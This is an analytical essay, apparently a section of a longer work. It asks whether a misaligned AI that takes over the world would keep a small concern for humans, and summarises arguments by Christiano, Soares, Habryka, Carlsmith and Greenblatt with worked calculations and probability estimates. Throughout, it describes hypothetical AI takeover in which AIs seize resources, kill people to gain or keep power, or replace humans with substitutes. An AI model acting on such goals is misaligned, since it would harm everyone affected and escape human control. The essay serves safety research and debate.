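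A more direct experiment would give models of different sizes a simulated estate to manage. The experimenters would first ask each model to rank forests, farms and mines, adding small payments to find any pairs it couldn't rank. They would then let it run the estate for many simulated years, count the land it left alone and remind it of any fields it seemed to have forgotten. If the more coherent models cleared land that the others had left alone out of neglect or indecision, that would be the first direct evidence for the argument from incoherence. If they kept the forests they had ranked highly and cleared the rest, their values would predict what they spared better than their coherence would.

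## Does a small concern for others survive as an agent becomes coherent?

An AI that spared only what it valued would spare humans only if it valued them or wanted something that required them to live. In 2023, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Oliver Habryka debated whether an AI that took over the world would have even a tiny concern for humans, and whether that concern would last. The debate took place in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a post on LessWrong, the forum Habryka runs. A 2024 post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, reprints most of the exchange and drew further replies.

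Christiano used "kindness" narrowly to mean respecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, and he measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping them get what they want. He set aside AIs that hate humans and argued against the claim that an AI would be so indifferent to people that it would use them for their atoms.

Christiano thought humanity would give weak agents far more than a millionth of its resources. The conservation spending described earlier supports this. A trillionth is only about $100 a year from everyone on Earth combined. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that people would pay much more than this for things like treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely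 the right way, living humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

As Christiano understood them, Soares and Yudkowsky put about a 90% chance on an AI's kindness being below a trillionth. Humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, are more than a million times kinder than that, so he wanted to know what made them so unusual.

Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents behind human kindness. For example, people needed to trade favours, and they used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replied that if ten separate accidents all made humans kinder, other minds would probably have accidents of their own. AI training supplies some candidates, since models learn to imitate kind people and developers reward them for seeming kind. He was more persuaded by the objection that evolution shaped human kindness before people were very clever, whereas developers keep training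 an AI as it becomes smarter. But he thought this further training would remove kindness only if kindness was a handicap.

He also argued that messy preferences make kindness more likely. Suppose an AI ends up with 100 drives, each with a 1% chance of being kind. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one drive is kind is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a single accident determines whether all the drives are kind, the probability is 1%.

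Christiano called such preferences "diverse and incoherent", but only the diversity matters in this example, because an AI could make consistent trade-offs among all 100 drives and still keep the kind one. In his argument, having many different drives makes an agent more likely to want others to survive. Under the second premise of the argument from incoherence, by contrast, other species survive because humans fail to pursue their strongest goals.

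An AI that starts with a small concern for humans might lose it altogether. It might keep the concern but care more about what it would have to give up to spare humans. Or it might come to understand the concern in a way that no longer protects the people who exist.

### Losing the concern

Becoming coherent does not normally give an agent a reason to drop something it values. An AI that wants humans to live will expect more of them to die if it loses that wish, which gives it a reason to keep the wish. One commenter argued that an AI with anything like kindness would therefore steer its own development towards something recognizably kind.

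Circular preferences are an exception, because the agent has to give up at least one of them. But coherence does not determine which one, as with the landowner's preferences among forest, timber and farm.

Another commenter expected AIs to remove their concern for humans because wasting resources would put them at a competitive disadvantage. If that happened, the cause would be competition (discussed in the section on capability and coherence), which would threaten a coherent AI's concern as much as an incoherent one's.

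### The price of sunlight

An AI can also keep its concern and still let everyone die. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky's figure for what an AI would lose by leaving Earth a gap in its solar collectors comes from simple geometry. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πr², where *r* is Earth's radius. Sunlight at Earth's distance *d* spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth therefore catches

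r² / 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output. The same share of world output would be about $48,000 a year.

Whether an AI would pay this depends on how it values resources as well as on how much it cares. Suppose first that its utility is linear in energy, and that using all of the Sun's output for its other goals would be worth 1. Let *k* be the value it places on leaving Earth its sunlight. The AI leaves the gap only if

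k > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that values Earth at a billionth would leave the gap, but one that values it at a ten-billionth would close it, even though it sincerely prefers that people live.

Now consider a logarithmic AI, like the agent in the first section. It gives a share *y* of the Sun's output to humans and uses the rest itself, and its utility is

U = (1 − w) ln(1 − y) + w ln(y)

where *w* is the weight it gives to humans. At the best division, moving a little more energy to humans gains exactly as much as it loses:

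w / y = (1 − w) / (1 − y)

The solution is y = w, so humans get a share equal to their weight. The two kinds of AI can treat Earth very differently:

| Size of the concern (*k* or *w*) | Linear AI | Energy that the logarithmic AI gives humans, compared with the sunlight Earth gets now |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth | Spares Earth's sunlight | 2,200 times as much |
| A billionth | Spares Earth's sunlight | 2.2 times as much |
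| A ten-billionth | Takes it | 22% |
| A trillionth | Takes it | 0.2% |

Earth would freeze if it received only 0.2% of its current sunlight, or about a trillionth of the Sun's output, but people might survive indoors. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. A trillionth of the Sun's output is nearly 500 times that, which leaves a good deal for growing food and keeping warm. Christiano thought that at a trillionth, it mattered whether an AI might just store people's minds and run them later, but at a billionth he didn't think humans would have to die at all.

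Under the logarithmic formula, the AI would give up almost anything rather than leave humans with nothing, because ln(y) falls without limit as *y* approaches zero. If we replace ln(y) with ln(1 + y/s), where *s* is a small constant, the AI gives humans a share of roughly w − s, or nothing when *w* is below *s*. An AI with a weight of a millionth can also give humans nothing if it values every unit of energy at a constant rate in both uses, because it will put everything into the use it values more. Christiano's definition avoids this problem by counting what an agent would actually spend, so finding a faint preference for human welfare in an AI would not show that the AI was kind in his sense.

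An AI that spares humans may lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. Christiano thinks that an AI developing at full speed would wreck Earth's climate, and that keeping the planet livable would delay it by about a month. For a patient AI with billions of years ahead, a month is a minuscule loss. But if it discounts the future at 10% a year, as some of the whale owners did, it loses about 0.8% of everything it expects to gain, which is eight million times as much as a billionth. To keep the loss below a billionth, it would have to discount the future by less than about one part in 80 million a year. Any constant discount rate is coherent, so the AI's patience can determine the outcome, as it did in Colin Clark's model of whaling.

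Coherence does matter for an AI whose concern is slightly too small. An AI that values Earth at a ten-billionth might leave the gap by accident, like the whale owner who never finished the calculation, and close it once it became more coherent. This supports the argument from incoherence, but only for agents that already value humans less than the resources needed to spare them.

Incoherence can also stop an agent from acting on a concern for humans that is large enough to save them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that people and organizations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. An AI might likewise be willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans but never get round to it, in which case making it more coherent would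 save people.

### A cheaper human

Soares's main reply to Christiano was that an agent need not spend even a trillionth of its resources on something if it prefers a similar option. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if he could instead spend that $5 satisfying them in a way that led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. He doubted that humans were kind in Christiano's sense, because people who help weaker creatures also want to improve them.

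Suppose an AI enjoys human company and sets aside a trillionth of the Sun's output for it, about 383 terawatts. A person's body needs 100 watts. The AI then invents a puppet that needs one watt and is equally good company. The energy that supports one person could support 100 puppets, so an AI that wants as much company as possible replaces every person with puppets. Its preferences are coherent, and it still devotes the same amount of energy to company.

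A taste for variety would change this. If the AI's enjoyment were ln(people) + ln(puppets), it would give half the energy to each, and 190 terawatts is far more than 8 billion bodies need. The AI would also refuse the exchange if it cared about the particular people alive now, because a puppet can't substitute for someone else's survival.

A reader of Greenblatt's *Notes* gave an example of an AI that cares in this way. It loses one unit of utility for each person it kills, gains 10 from a star that humans use as they like, and gains 1,000 from a star that it uses itself. If it killed 8 billion people, it would lose 8 billion units, as much as it could gain from using 8 million stars. It would therefore slow its expansion to keep people alive, but it would never give them a star. The reader thought there was only about a 1% chance that an AI would be built with preferences like these. They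 thought a garbled concern for humans was much more likely to produce crude simulated people who praise the AI's work all day.

In these examples, the danger comes from what the AI values, and coherence makes the AI act on those values consistently. An incoherent AI might keep people around out of habit after inventing the puppets, as some farmers may have kept a horse for a while after buying a tractor.

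Christiano thought Soares was making kindness look harder than it is. If you try to help some creatures and they hate what you are doing, he argued, you try something else. Most people, he said, would ask the creatures, learn that they didn't want to die, and not kill them. He imagined a weaker species debating whether humans were about to murder them. One member predicts that humans will remake their society in a way that is just as bad. Christiano thought ordinary respect for autonomy would be enough to prevent that outcome.

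Soares answered that the creatures might agree to every step. Suppose an AI offers people a better memory, then freedom from loneliness, then freedom from needing friends. Someone might accept each offer and end up as a person they would originally have refused to become. Soares compared this to letting teenagers commit permanently to their current philosophies. His worry depends partly on the *humans* being incoherent, because people with stable, consistent preferences who could see where the offers led would turn them down.

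Another participant asked why a careful agent wouldn't just leave such creatures alone. Vladimir Nesov similarly proposed, as a first approximation to kindness, giving the weaker society some resources and letting it run without interference. This would resemble a strict nature reserve, and it would avoid most of the problems in Soares's examples because the agent wouldn't be granting wishes.

Soares moved slightly towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep humans and warp them instead of killing them, and said that Christiano's argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand. He still doubted that an AI would treat people well in the ordinary sense.

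### Why these people?

Habryka made a deeper objection. He thought an AI with roughly human abilities might value the preferences of existing beings, but that this idea would stop making sense once the AI had thought much harder and shed any status-quo bias. It would then have no obvious reason to favour the people alive in 2022 over all the people who could have lived instead. An AI's ideal human might be as unlike actual humans as a sweet is unlike a fruit. He speculated that a language model's ideal human might be a mind designed to produce internet text.

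Habryka compared this to losing belief in gods. Someone in an earlier age might have been shocked that people in the future would do nothing for the gods. People today don't feel they have abandoned part of their morality, because they no longer think there are any gods to help. Habryka expected a much more capable mind to find concepts such as "agent", "existing" and "preference" equally confused.

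Christiano replied that this was really a prediction about what people would want after long reflection, and he did not believe that humans would eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing beings. Even a 99% loss might not be fatal. If an AI began by giving a millionth of its resources to humans and reflection removed 99% of that, the remaining hundred-millionth would still be about 22 times what the AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. Habryka's prediction is worse for humans because he expects the concern to shift to something else, so it might not reach living people at all.

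Favouring existing people could be incoherent, depending on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose an AI could find either humans or a happier species, and would keep whichever it found rather than replace it with the other. If we describe an outcome only by who is alive at the end, the AI prefers humans in one case and the happier species in the other, so no single ranking fits both choices.

But "the AI killed everyone and replaced them" and "humans never existed" are different histories, and it is reasonable to care about the difference because the people in the first wanted to live. Johan Gustafsson's rule against trivial distinctions, from the section on money pumps, would presumably allow this one. A coherent AI can therefore give special weight to whoever already exists. If it decides on reflection that this is just status-quo bias, it has changed its values for some reason other than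 the axioms.

Concern for existing animals also differs from wanting to conserve their species. One commenter loathed factory farming and would spend a large part of their own resources to end it, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. These preferences are consistent. An AI with the same attitude to humans might treat everyone alive very well and see no reason for another generation to exist.

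Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process that could produce the kind of change Habryka expects. An agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians have done this with many everyday moral rules. Someone who cares about pandas, whales and the neighbour's dog might decide that they had valued animal happiness all along, and then stop minding whether pandas die out, as long as enough other animals are happy. This makes values more coherent in the sense of simpler and more unified. Expected utility theory does not require it, since an agent with a thousand unrelated concerns and fixed trade-offs among them also satisfies its axioms.

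Several people doubted that reflection would be so destructive. Greenblatt found it implausible that most humans would, on reflection, want to end human life to use the resources for something else. He wrote that he might let copies of himself disappear for a better use, partly because he would agree to it, but that he would probably want to keep people who objected. He also expected many agents to make trades or binding commitments before they reflected. He thought this was probably unwise, but it could protect weaker beings. For example, an AI might irrevocably hand Earth over to humans before concluding, after a thousand years of reflection, that it had never really cared about them.

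Another commenter argued that an AI that respects weak agents would not search for the plan that scored highest on an internal measure of respect. "A nice person isn't being maximally nice, nor do they wish to be," they wrote. If that is right, an AI might never subject the concept to the extreme optimization that Habryka thinks would break it. It would still have to decide who counts as a weak agent, and its other goals could give it a motive to decide that no one does.

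In reply to the claim that a kind AI would steer its own reflection, Habryka said he expected the process to seem horrifying to him, though not to the AI. He gave the example of people in the effective altruism movement who had reasoned their way to a form of utilitarianism that appalled him, although they endorsed every step. So an AI can protect what it regards as kindness and still end up with something its victims would not recognize as kindness. Christiano's confidence in human reflection is therefore only moderate evidence about an AI, which may begin with different ideas about how to reflect.

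### Botflies without the pain

In the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares gave a related answer to the hope that AIs will preserve humans as humans preserve nature. They doubt this mainly because they expect an AI's desires to be too strange to include such a drive. But they also argue that a humanlike drive would not save us, because people favour pandas over earwigs and might change even the species they preserve.

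The young of botflies, screwworm flies and jewel wasps grow inside living animals and eat their way out. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people with good enough technology would at least make these insects supply an anaesthetic or lay their eggs in plants. Soares had made the same point to Christiano two years earlier, saying that people who set out to preserve the environment might also want to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that treated humanity similarly, he argued, would end up with a facsimile of humanity.

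In this case the pressure does come partly from coherence. Many people want to leave nature alone and also dislike the idea of larvae eating an animal alive. They can easily hold both attitudes while nobody can redesign a botfly. Once somebody can, a coherent person has to decide how much pain to accept for the sake of wildness. A consistent person could still leave the botfly as it is, if they value untouched nature highly enough, or change its diet.

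The comparison with humans is weaker in one respect, because botflies have no preference about whether their descendants eat leaves, while people could tell an AI that they wanted to keep loneliness and sad songs. An AI that cared about their preferences would have a reason to listen, but one that cared about humanity only as people care about a landscape would not. A conservation value might therefore be worse for an AI to have than Christiano's kindness.

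### An AI that will not kill

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this distinction in *Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay named after an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. He argues that a nice agent gives some weight to other agents' preferences just because those agents have them. Neither Clippy nor a strict utilitarian does this. With unlimited power, the utilitarian would turn human bodies into whatever produces the most pleasure per atom. So even an agent with a very humane-sounding goal can end up replacing humans if it maximizes that goal without regard to who is already there.

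Carlsmith imagines the podcaster Lex Fridman waking up in a peaceful civilization that spends everything on paperclips. Fridman likes fun far more than paperclips, but Carlsmith thinks he should mostly leave the inhabitants alone. People already do this with neighbours whose hobbies seem pointless to them, and don't seize a garage just because it is full of stamps.

A later essay, Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, concerns AIs that restrain themselves by rules about their own actions. Carlsmith accepts that an AI that pursues long-term outcomes extremely hard, without giving real weight to exactly the right ones, will produce a result nearly worthless to humans. But he thinks developers could aim for AIs that choose actions mainly by whether they are acceptable. An agent with a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if refusing will lead it to tell five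 lies later. An AI with a similar rule against killing could not replace people with puppets, however much it liked puppets, because it would have to kill the people first.

Such an agent does not act to minimize the total number of lies or killings. Some writers on AI consider this incoherent and think a capable AI would get rid of it, but Carlsmith disagrees. He argues that on Monday the AI can have consistent preferences that give enormous weight to not killing on Monday, and on Tuesday it can have the same preferences about Tuesday. Its utility function changes from day to day, but the coherence theorems don't refer to time, so they don't obviously forbid this. He adds that even if such an agent did lose something, the loss might be small. A person who wants to be more successful usually gains more from a public speaking class than from making their preferences immune to money pumps.

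However, rules have gaps. An AI that wants the land but won't kill anyone could persuade people to stop having children. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals may look for the nearest strategy its rules don't block, and that its goals and rules will conflict. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to refuse power.

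### How many people would die?

Some participants have estimated the probabilities involved. These are guesses, but they show which disagreements matter most. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He thought indifference was a less likely cause than war between AIs, weak AIs that killed people to win or keep control, or AIs whose preferences about Earth left no room for humans.

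Another commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone if it killed that many. They later lowered the 50% estimate to about 20%, and gave a 40% chance that a takeover would kill more than half of people.

Greenblatt's *Notes* contain the most detailed estimate. If misaligned AIs took over, he expects about half of all people to die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He considers three causes:

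| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|
| AIs' industrial growth makes Earth unlivable | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs want people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of very many deaths |
| AIs kill people in order to gain or keep power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

(The last row assumes that industrial growth has not already caused extinction.)

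Only industrial growth is a cause that a tiny concern could do much about. Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have some small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as a distant alien civilization, would pay them to. He puts the chance that a small motive would fail at about 20%, so he arrives at

0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

or a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. The reader who described the AI with the stars put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%. With that figure in place of 85%, the result falls to about 10%, and industrial growth would kill nearly everyone in most of the remaining cases.

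Soares, posting as So8res, expects any weak preferences about humans to become distorted, and doubts that the people who now exist would be the best way to satisfy those preferences. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin says he thinks people would fight back rather than die passively as factories spread. He expects a takeover to end either with relatively few deaths or with extinction.
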